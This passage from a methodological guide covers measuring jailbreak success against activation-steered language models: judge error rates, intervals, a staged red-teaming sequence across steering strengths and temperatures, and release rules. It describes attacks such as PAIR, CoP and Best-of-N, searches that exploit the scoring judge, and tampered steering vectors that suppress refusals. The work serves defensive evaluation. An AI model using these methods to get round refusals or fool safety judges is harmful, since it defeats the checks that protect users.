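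A forecast made at one steering strength may not hold at another, because steering changes p by different amounts for different goals. The tester therefore has to fit the curve again whenever α changes, but can use fewer responses than the main experiment by Feng and colleagues, which used 15,900 for each combination of attack and model. When they fitted the curve to only 40 of the 159 goals, which takes 4,000 responses, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

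## Judging responses and stating uncertainty

A judge's mistakes can change an attack success rate (ASR) by ten percentage points or more. Collecting more responses reduces sampling error but doesn't remove these mistakes. Testers can also easily underestimate sampling error by treating related responses as independent.

### The judge-error formula

A judge can miss a harmful response or mark a harmless one as harmful. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful. If a is the true rate of harmful responses, then

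expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet system A scores 46% on average and system B scores 60%. These numbers imply the following error rates:

| System | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
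|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The judge misses more of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Its overall accuracy is the same for both, so reporting only accuracy would hide this difference.

False positives matter most when a model refuses nearly everything. If both systems had a true rate of 2%, the same error rates would give scores of about 17% and 31%, and nearly all of each score would come from harmless responses wrongly counted as harmful.

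Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that two different judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as a harmful answer. In the same work, Claude Haiku appeared safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with an ASR of 24% against 40%, but less safe under a language model judge, with 64% against 36%.

### How steering can change a judge's errors

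Steering can change a reply's style, format and coherence, and all three may affect a judge's verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A compliance vector makes these apologies rarer, so a judge might flag more of the steered model's replies even if their content is no worse.

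A JSON vector could cause a different error. If the model puts its refusal inside a JSON field, the reply no longer starts with "Sorry", and a judge that looks for refusals at the start would count it as harmful. At high steering strengths, the judge may also have to classify fragments of text. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that flagged replies containing only special marker tokens, until the researchers filtered them out. *Genesis Steering* (2026) gives its judge a separate label for gibberish, which never counts as a jailbreak.

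Schwinn and colleagues measured how badly judges can do on unfamiliar text. They attacked four models with five methods, using 100 HarmBench goals, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. Four published judges did only slightly better than guessing, on average, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on replies to plain requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

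These figures exaggerate how often judges err in an ordinary test. The human labellers saw only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right. The study didn't include steered models, but it shows that a judge's accuracy depends on the combination of model and attack, so accuracy measured on unsteered models may not hold for steered ones.

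### Checking the judge on each steered configuration

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, checked their judge on models whose activations they had edited by adding or removing a refusal direction. Two people independently labelled 300 replies from the experiments behind the paper's main claims, seeing only the request and the reply, not which model or edit had produced it. The judge, Llama Guard 3 8B, agreed with them on 92 of the 97 replies for which the team had stored its verdicts. In all five errors, the judge marked a harmless reply as harmful.

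Despite this agreement rate of 94.8%, the judge probably overcounted harmful replies in one experiment. As a control, the team removed a random direction from RWKV-6, a language model that doesn't use the attention mechanism of ordinary transformers. The judge labelled 32.3% of the resulting replies harmful, while the human labellers found only 1 harmful reply in a sample of 17, or 5.9%. The sample is small, but a true rate of 32.3% would rarely produce so few harmful replies. Someone who trusted the judge would have concluded that removing a random direction did a lot of damage.

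The 94.8% is also somewhat inflated, because Bosco and Srinivasan excluded 34 replies on which the two people disagreed, and those were probably among the hardest to judge.

A tester should therefore check the judge separately on the unsteered model and on each steered configuration. People should label some replies that the judge flagged and some that it didn't, without knowing which are which. A random sample might contain very few harmful replies. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sampled by the judge's label for this reason, although its judge checked steered text for a target concept rather than for harm.

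Suppose the judge flags 80 of a steered model's 400 replies. People then read 50 of the flagged replies and find 40 harmful, and read 50 of the others and find 2 harmful. The estimated shares of all replies are

harmful and flagged = 20% × 40/50 = 16%

harmful but not flagged = 80% × 2/50 = 3.2%

The true rate is therefore about 19.2%, close to the judge's 20%. The judge's TPR is 16/19.2, or 83%, and its FPR is 4/80.8, or 5%. Its two kinds of error nearly cancel out here, but they might not at another steering strength. If people had read only the flagged replies, they would not have found the 3.2% of replies that the judge missed.

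Once the tester knows the error rates, they can rearrange the judge-error formula to correct later results from the same configuration:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The accuracy of the correction depends on the human labels. In the example, 2 harmful replies out of 50 is compatible with a true share between 1% and 14%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives intervals that account for both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the test itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the labelled set is small, and that sharing one labelled set between models is risky if the judge is more accurate on some than on others. Correcting a steered model's ASR with labels from the unsteered model carries that risk. The correction also becomes unreliable when the TPR and FPR are close, because the formula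 then divides by a number near zero.

When harmful replies are rare, two judges can agree on most replies but still often disagree about which ones are harmful. *Genesis Steering* compared its judge with the HarmBench classifier on 45,200 replies from steered models, and the two agreed on 94.9% of them. But the judge flagged only 10.0% of the replies and the classifier 11.5%, so most of the agreement was about harmless ones. These figures imply that both flagged about 8.2% of the replies and at least one flagged 13.3%, so they agreed on only about 62% of the replies that either considered harmful. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement.

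Labellers also need a written rule for partial answers. Schwinn and colleagues count a reply as harmful if it gives some relevant information with heavy caveats. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), which measures refusals of harmless requests, counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. Its judge disagreed with a person on only 2 of 250 replies, both times over whether the refusal was partial or full.

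### Attacks that exploit the judge

An adaptive attacker searches for prompts whose replies the judge labels harmful, and some of those labels will be wrong. Even an attacker who only retries can find such errors. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If those errors are independent, an attacker with 50 tries per goal will appear to succeed on 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, of the goals.

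Schwinn and colleagues found that this was a serious problem for Best-of-N, the attack that sends many random variations of a request. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks they compared, but it dropped to last place when they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. The correction is rough because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed and treats each success as if it depended on a single flagged reply.

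An attack that uses the judge's score to choose its next prompt can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an attacking model against a prompt injection defence. The model learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score but revealed nothing useful about the defence. In their jailbreak tests, the score that guided the attack included the HarmBench classifier's output, so their manual checks of the successful attacks were essential.

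Schwinn and colleagues report that human labellers didn't find replies consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed. This might mean the later steps were exploiting the judge. But the labellers rated only flagged replies, so the total number of harmful replies could still have increased.

A second judge that the attack doesn't use can reveal some cases where the attack exploits the judge guiding it. This is probably happening if ASR rises during the search under the guiding judge but stays flat under the second. The second judge should come from a different model family, because similar models may make similar mistakes.

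Different judges often make the same errors. In the study by Schwinn and colleagues, the judges agreed almost unanimously about the replies to some harmful requests but were wrong according to the human labels. Averaging several judges' scores didn't solve the problem. So when two judges agree that an attack succeeded, a person still needs to read the replies, or a random sample of them if there are too many.

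It also helps to keep searching after the first flagged reply. If people confirm 30% of flagged replies as harmful and the errors are independent, one flagged reply has a 30% chance of being harmful, while five have an 83% chance of including at least one harmful reply. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal.

### Repeated verdicts and judge temperature

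A judge that samples its verdicts can give different verdicts on the same reply. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, ran its judge at temperature 1.0, which allows this variation.

When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts on a reply instead of one, the ASR dropped by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. For example, PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80%.

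They conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success by 12 to 24 points, but this doesn't follow, because requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is a very strict rule. If the judge calls a reply harmful 90% of the time, the reply may well be harmful, but it has only a 35% chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A majority vote over nine verdicts would count it as harmful 99.9% of the time. Neither rule helps if the judge is consistently wrong.

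The paper is inconsistent about the effect of judge temperature. Its introduction says that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 "inflates" the single-verdict attack success rate (ASR) by up to 54 points, but its results section says that the same change "collapses" ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, is for an attack called Crescendo under the ten-verdict rule, which requires ten successful verdicts in a row. The results section is more plausible because random verdicts make ten in a row harder to get. Most tests don't use the ten-verdict rule, and the effect on a single verdict is probably much smaller than 54 points.

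The evaluation set also seems to have been very small. The paper gives two figures for its size, and if the lower one, 10 prompts, is correct, a single prompt could change a result by 10 percentage points. Both judges were versions of Llama Guard, a classifier, and the team notes that judges that write out their reasoning or scores may respond differently to temperature.

When testing a steered model, the simplest policy is to run the judge at temperature 0, where the verdicts in that study didn't vary, and to report that setting. If the judge has to sample, the tester can average several verdicts on each reply, using the same number for every configuration.

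### Intervals for a single rate

If 5 of 50 goals succeed, the measured ASR is 10%, but another 50 goals of the same kind would probably give a different number. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which still works when the rate is near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate r from n independent results, its limits are

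[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Successes | Observed ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 4–21% |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 11–33% |

Xiong and colleagues reported these results for PAIR on Llama-2-7B-Chat without steering and with the compliance vector. The attack success rate doubled, but the intervals overlap a lot, so the results on these 50 goals alone are weak evidence of an increase.

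Comparing the two intervals ignores the fact that both versions of the model faced the same goals. A tester can learn more by comparing only the goals where the outcomes differ. If the unsteered model failed on five goals, and the steered model failed on those five and five others, all five differences go in the same direction. If steering had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way 1 time in 16. If steering instead added eight failures and removed three, the evidence would be much weaker, although the totals would still be 5 and 10. This comparison requires a record of the result for every goal.

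### Resampling goals and responses

The Wilson formula assumes that the n results are independent, and repeated responses to the same goal usually aren't. Suppose a tester draws 50 responses for each of 100 goals, and 20 goals always succeed and the other 80 never do. Treating these as 5,000 independent results gives an ASR of 20% with an interval of 19–21%. But the repeats added no information about other goals, so the interval should be based on 20 successes in 100 goals, which gives 13–29%.

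Monteuuis and colleagues mistakenly treat every pairing of a prompt with a random seed as an independent result. Bosco and Srinivasan avoid this mistake in an experiment on detecting harmful prompts. They ran 15 repetitions for each of eight categories of harm and treated the category as the independent unit. For one result, this gave an interval about three times as wide as the one they would have got by treating all 120 runs as independent.

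A bootstrap handles goals and responses together. To compare a steered model with an unsteered one, the tester:

1. draws 100 goals at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats
2. for each goal drawn, draws responses at random from those stored for each model, again allowing repeats
3. computes the ASR of both models and subtracts one from the other
4. repeats these steps several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

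Drawing the same goals for both models preserves the pairing. A tester who corrects for judge error should also resample the human-labelled replies each time, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the TPR and FPR.

The bootstrap can't show how much an adaptive attack's result depends on luck in the search, because it reuses the prompts that one search found. Monteuuis and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds. The ASR usually varied by no more than 20 points between seeds, but by 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge under the ten-verdict rule. They suggest averaging over at least three seeds. With three seeds, an attack that makes 50 queries per goal would need 150, so a tester with limited resources might repeat the search only at the most important settings.

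### When no response is harmful

Resampling also fails when a prompt has produced no harmful responses, because every resample will contain none either. The tester can instead find the largest p, the chance of a harmful response, that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. For 100 independent samples of one prompt,

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3%. A quick approximation for n samples is 3/n.

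If each response has a 3% chance of being harmful, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%, chance of getting at least one harmful response. The true p may be far below 3%, and may even be zero, but 100 harmless responses can't rule out a prompt that would usually work within 50 tries.

To claim with 95% confidence that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed less than 5% of the time, the tester must show that p, the chance that a single response is harmful, is below about 0.1%. This requires around 2,900 responses with none harmful, which is feasible for a few important prompts but takes a lot of compute for a whole benchmark. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. If it catches only 80% of them, the upper limit on p after 100 responses with none flagged rises from 3% to about 3.7%.

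## Testing attack, strength and decoding together

The main studies of steering and refusal have each varied only one or two of the attack, the steering strength and the decoding policy.

| Study | Attacks | Steering strengths | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Plain requests and two fixed templates | Seven, from −1.5 to 1.5 | Greedy |
| Xiong and colleagues | Plain requests and three adaptive attacks | One setting per vector under attack, five with plain requests | Not stated |
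| Cao and colleagues | Plain requests | Five, from 1 to 5 | Sampled on one benchmark, greedy on another |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Plain requests | Several, from 0.5 to 2 times the average activation length | Greedy |

A literature search turned up no steering study that varies all three, though one may exist.

Xiong and colleagues come closest to testing a realistic attacker, but they varied steering strength separately from their attacks. They measured how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 100 plainly worded harmful questions at five strengths, then ran adaptive attacks at a single setting for each vector. The results therefore don't show whether weaker steering would have helped the attacker less.

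Cao and colleagues tested both sampling and greedy decoding, but on different benchmarks, with different token limits and scoring rules. On StrongREJECT they sampled at temperature 1, allowed 600 tokens and counted any harmfulness score above zero. On HEx-PHI they used greedy decoding, allowed 256 tokens and counted only the highest harmfulness score. All six steered models gave more harmful answers on HEx-PHI, but the two benchmarks also contain different requests, so this is not evidence that greedy decoding is riskier.

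Combining results from separate tests of attack, strength and decoding doesn't replace testing them together. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, steering's average effect on Qwen 14B was about six times as large under prefix injection as on plain requests, but on Qwen 3B it was less than half as large, so no single multiplier would convert the plain-request results into the attack results for both models.

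### The cost of testing every cell

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with a JSON vector applied at a constant strength. They choose five strengths (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) and three decoding policies (greedy, temperature 0.7 and temperature 1, without top-k or top-p), which gives 15 cells. Ten responses to each of 100 goals in every cell require

15 × 100 × 10 = 15,000 generations

An adaptive attack with 200 queries per goal in every cell requires

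15 × 100 × 200 = 300,000 generations

Each response also needs a verdict from the judge, and the attacking model has to write the prompts.

Experiments of this size are possible. Chouldechova and colleagues generated 240,100 responses from each of two models to test decoding settings, but they did not steer the models or search for better prompts. Repeating a full adaptive attack at every setting for every new steering vector would be too expensive for most developers.

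### Which cells count

In the invented example, the developer plans to deploy the model at α = 1 and temperature 0.7. Customers can set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 1 but can't change the strength, so they can reach all three cells at α = 1. The developer might later raise α to 1.5 if customers complain about broken JSON, or lower it to 0.5 if the vector affects other replies. Nobody plans to use α = 2, where the text starts to become incoherent. The cells at α = 0 are for comparison.

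Future steering strengths are hard to predict. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe current practice as ad hoc tuning, and a new vector may need a very different α. Cao and colleagues used α = 9 with a vector from a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, and α = 3 with one from a version with more training. The developer can make the list of possible cells more reliable by setting an upper limit on α in the software and requiring approval to exceed it.

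A developer could rightly object that basing the release decision on cells nobody can reach exaggerates the risk. If the highest ASR is at α = 2 and no user or planned update can reach that strength, that ASR doesn't measure the product's risk. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between red teaming that measures a rate and red teaming that proves a behaviour is possible. A harmful answer in an unreachable cell is useful only for proving that the behaviour is possible.

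Still, the unreachable cells show how much room for error the developer has. In the strength sweep by Cao and colleagues, the rate of coherent harmful answers rose from 8.63% at α = 2 to 37.38% at α = 2.5. Anyone deploying that vector at α = 2 would want to know that such a small increase in strength had so large an effect. The developer may also be wrong about what users can reach, for example if the server accepts values that the interface hides. It is therefore sensible to screen and report the unreachable cells but leave them out of the release rule.

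### A cheaper sequence

The developer can concentrate the compute-intensive searches on a few cells. Before starting, they randomly split 200 goals into two groups of 100 and keep the second group for the final stage.

1. **Screen all 15 cells.** For each goal in the first group, the developer draws five responses to the plain request and five to a stored jailbreak. The jailbreak is there because a model can withstand it and the steering separately but fail when they are combined. This takes 15,000 generations. The greedy cells could use fewer, since most of the repeated responses will be identical.
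2. **Attack five cells.** These are the three that users can reach, the cell with the highest screening result among those a later update might enter, and the unsteered model at temperature 0.7. With 50 goals and 200 queries per goal, this takes 50,000 generations.
3. **Replay the successful prompts in the other cells.** Suppose the searches find 30 working prompts. Three responses to each in the other 14 cells take 1,260 generations.
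4. **Confirm the results.** The developer runs new searches in the same five cells with new random seeds and the 100 goals they kept aside. This takes 100,000 generations.

The total is 166,260. Attacking every cell once would take 300,000, and adding the same confirmation would bring that to 400,000.

Suppose the screen gives these results, where a goal counts as a success if at least one of its ten responses is harmful:

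| α | Greedy | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| 2 | 7% | 8% | 5% |

The highest rate is at α = 1.5 and temperature 1, so the developer adds this cell to the list for the second stage. The rate is lower at α = 2 and temperature 1, probably because the text is incoherent, and the developer can check this by reading some of the replies.

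Replays can reveal attacks that the screen missed. If prompts found at α = 1.5 also work at α = 0.5, where the screen found almost none, that cell needs its own search. A replay rate isn't directly comparable with the result of one 200-query search, because the replayed prompts come from five searches that together used up to 1,000 queries per goal. As with any stored prompts, a low replay rate is only weak evidence of safety.

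### What the sequence can miss

The biggest risk is that the screen directs the searches to the wrong cells. Xiong and colleagues tested plain requests and the adaptive attack CoP on the same three models, which allows a rough check. With the compliance vector, the results were as follows:

| Model | Plain requests | CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.5% | 81.25% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 25.5% | 93.5% |
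| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16% | 94.25% |

Llama-3 is the least safe model and Llama-2 the safest when tested with plain requests, but the ranking is exactly reversed under CoP. Within each model, both tests gave the same order: the compliance vector was the least safe, the JSON vector was next, and the unsteered model was the safest. This agreement is reassuring because the sequence relies on comparisons within one model. But nine combinations of model and steering are little evidence, and none of them compares strengths or decoding policies.

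Risk can also be high when the screening result is low. In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues tested the compliance vector on two more models with 50 goals. Plain requests succeeded on 2% of goals for Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR, a variant of Llama-3, and on 6% for GPT-OSS-20B. CoP succeeded on 70% and 84%, up from 52% and 62% without steering. A developer who stopped after the screen would have missed nearly all of this risk. To check the screen, the developer can attack one more cell, chosen at random from those that looked safe. This takes 10,000 generations with 50 goals.

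The grid can also skip over a dangerous strength. The jump that Cao and colleagues found occurred within half a unit of α, which is the spacing of the invented grid. A steep rise between two neighbouring strengths is therefore a reason to screen a strength between them.

Every stage also depends on the same search method. If that method is weak, the searches and the confirmation will both give figures that are too low. Running a second search method in the deployed cell is a useful check and takes 20,000 generations with 100 goals.

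The second group of goals comes from the same collection as the first, so the confirmation doesn't show how the model handles other kinds of request. The source of the prompts can make a large difference. In *Chain of Risk*, a steering defence on MiMo-7B-RL-Zero cut unsafe outputs by 30.5% on prompts from the sources used to build the vectors, and by 48.0% on prompts from other sources. Another steering vector could instead do worse on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

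### Selection bias in the worst cell

The highest measured ASR in a grid tends to exceed that cell's true ASR because of chance. Suppose all 15 cells have a true ASR of 10%, and the developer tests each with a separate sample of 100 goals. The highest measured ASR averages about 15%, and in 86% of such tests at least one cell reaches 14% or more. The developer could easily conclude that one combination of strength and decoding is more dangerous than the others when all are equally safe.

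The same bias can make a setting look too safe. In this example, the lowest of the 15 results averages about 5%. A developer who tests a range of strengths and reports only the score of the safest-looking setting would report about half the true risk. This mistake is more harmful than the first because it leads the developer to release the model.

The bias is usually smaller when all the cells share the same goals, because an unusually easy set of goals then raises every result and has less effect on which cell ranks first. The bias also shrinks when one cell is clearly worse than the rest, and it is most serious when the leading cells are close. For example, Cao and colleagues compared 21 groups of layers by average harmfulness score, and the top two scored 0.4157 and 0.4065. A gap that small gives little reason to believe that the first group is actually more dangerous.

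Retesting the chosen cell on new goals removes the bias, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. The developer should use the second result as the estimate for that cell, not an average of the two. Suppose the first search at α = 1.5 and temperature 1 succeeds on 14 of 50 goals, or 28%, and the retest succeeds on 23 of 100. The estimate is then 23%, whether the drop is due to selection or ordinary variation.

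Confirmation can't rule out that another cell was worse. If the screen ranked the cells incorrectly, the developer will have an unbiased estimate for a cell that isn't the worst.

### Summaries and the release decision

Suppose the confirmation gives these results after 200 queries per goal:

| Cell | ASR |
|---|---|
| Unsteered, temperature 0.7 | 4% |
| α = 1, greedy | 5% |
| α = 1, temperature 0.7 (deployed) | 7% |
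| α = 1, temperature 1 | 12% |
| α = 1.5, temperature 1 | 23% |

Before testing, the developer set a limit of 10%. Whether the model passes depends on how they summarise the results.

| Summary | ASR | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed cell | 7% | Pass |
| Average of the three cells users can reach | 8% | Pass |
| Highest of the three cells users can reach | 12% | Fail |
| Highest cell, including the possible update | 23% | Fail |

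The deployed-cell figure is the right one for a product whose settings users can't change. Here users can change the temperature, so the figure covers only attackers who keep the deployed temperature.

A more basic problem with the average is that attackers choose their settings. Even if 95% of ordinary customers never change the temperature, someone looking for a harmful answer will try the setting that works best. The average also depends on which cells the developer includes. Averaging the screening results over all 15 cells gives 4.3%, and adding more cells with weak steering would lower that figure. An average can estimate how often ordinary users might encounter a harmful answer by accident, but only if the tests use ordinary prompts instead of adaptive attacks.

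The highest cell that users can reach is the best of these summaries for deliberate misuse. It can still underestimate the success of an attacker who combines temperatures, so the fairest test would vary both the temperature and the prompt within a single 200-query search.

The highest cell in a possible update is a reason to block the update, but not the current release, which doesn't have that setting.

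The model fails as configured because customers can set the temperature to 1. The developer could fix this without changing the vector by having the server reject temperatures above 0.7. The deployed setting would then have the highest rate, 7%, of any tested setting that users can reach.

Whether 7% is good enough depends on how certain the developer wants to be. With 7 successes in 100 goals, the 95% interval runs from 3% to 14%, so the true rate could be above the 10% limit. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to be below 10%, which allows at most 4 successes in 100. If the true rate is about 7%, the developer would need around 400 goals to meet that rule. Testing another 300 goals in the deployed cell takes 60,000 generations. For a model that could give dangerous help, the extra test is worth running, so the reasonable decision is to cap the temperature and delay the release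 until the results are in.

The comparison with the unsteered model is less clear. The ASR rose from 4% to 7%, a difference of three goals, which could be due to chance. A developer whose rule limited the increase in risk caused by steering, rather than the total risk, could not decide from these results. They would also need an unsteered search at each of the other temperatures.

All these verdicts assume that the developer set the limit and chose the summary before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer would be tempted to choose the figure for the deployed cell after the highest cell fails.

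### What to report

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the accompanying code. They add that these problems often can't be fixed afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

Two of the steering studies each report two different results for what appears to be the same setup. Xiong and colleagues report CoP's success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the compliance vector as 81.25% in one appendix table and 93% in another. The unsteered rates are 71% and 73% respectively, so steering added either about 10 points or 20. Cao and colleagues report results of 23.32% and 33.55% for Qwen3.5-27B on the same 313 requests, with the same type of vector, strength and layers. That difference might be due to a setting missing from one of the descriptions, or it might be chance.

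A report on a steered model should include:

- the model version, and the vector's source, length, layers and token positions
- every strength and decoding policy tested, including temperature, top-k, top-p and maximum response length
- which cells the developer deploys, which users can reach and which a later update might enter
- what the attacker could see, knew about the steering and could change
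- the attack method, the query budget and the success rate at smaller budgets
- the rule for counting repeated responses
- the judge, its measured error rates and the treatment of incoherent text
- results for the unsteered model under the same attack
- the number of cells screened, the reason for attacking each one, and separate results for the first search and the confirmation
- false refusals and the intended benefit in each cell that the developer might use
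- the release limit, the summary used to apply it and the date when the developer set them.

The developer should also keep a private log of each prompt, response, random seed and verdict, labelled by goal and cell. The developer can then recalculate the ASR under another counting rule without rerunning the test. The public report can leave out the prompts that worked and still describe the attack well enough for readers to judge how strong it was.

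### When to test again

How much of the sequence the developer has to repeat after a change depends on what changed.

| Change | Minimum new test |
|---|---|
| New vector, layers, token positions or model weights | The whole sequence |
| Strength or decoding policy moves to a cell with confirmed results | A replay of the stored prompts, to check that the software behaves as before |
| Strength or decoding policy moves to a cell without confirmed results | A new search in that cell |
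| Strength or decoding policy moves outside the tested range | A wider screen, then new searches |
| A stronger attack becomes available | New searches in the cells users can reach |

A small change in layers can matter as much as a large change in strength. Cao and colleagues steered four layers of Qwen3.5-27B at strength α = 3. The model gave coherent harmful answers to 14.38% of requests when they steered layers 21 to 24, and to 33.55% when they steered layers 22 to 25. Results from one set of layers are therefore a poor guide to results from another.

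A developer who gets a steering vector from someone else should test its safety even if it does its job well. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) warns that someone could tamper with the shared data used to make a harmless-looking vector so that the vector also suppresses refusals.

New model weights require a full test even when the vector stays the same. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 32B to detect when it was being steered, then tested it on 100 harmful requests. Without steering, the training raised the model's compliance rate from 1% to 23%. With a vector that promotes harmful compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength tested. Cao and colleagues found a similar problem after fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on secure code, which sounds harmless. The fine-tuned model gave coherent harmful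 answers to 9.9% of StrongREJECT requests and 15% of HEx-PHI requests, while the original gave none. Part of any change in the steered model's ASR may therefore come from the new weights, so the developer also has to retest the unsteered model.
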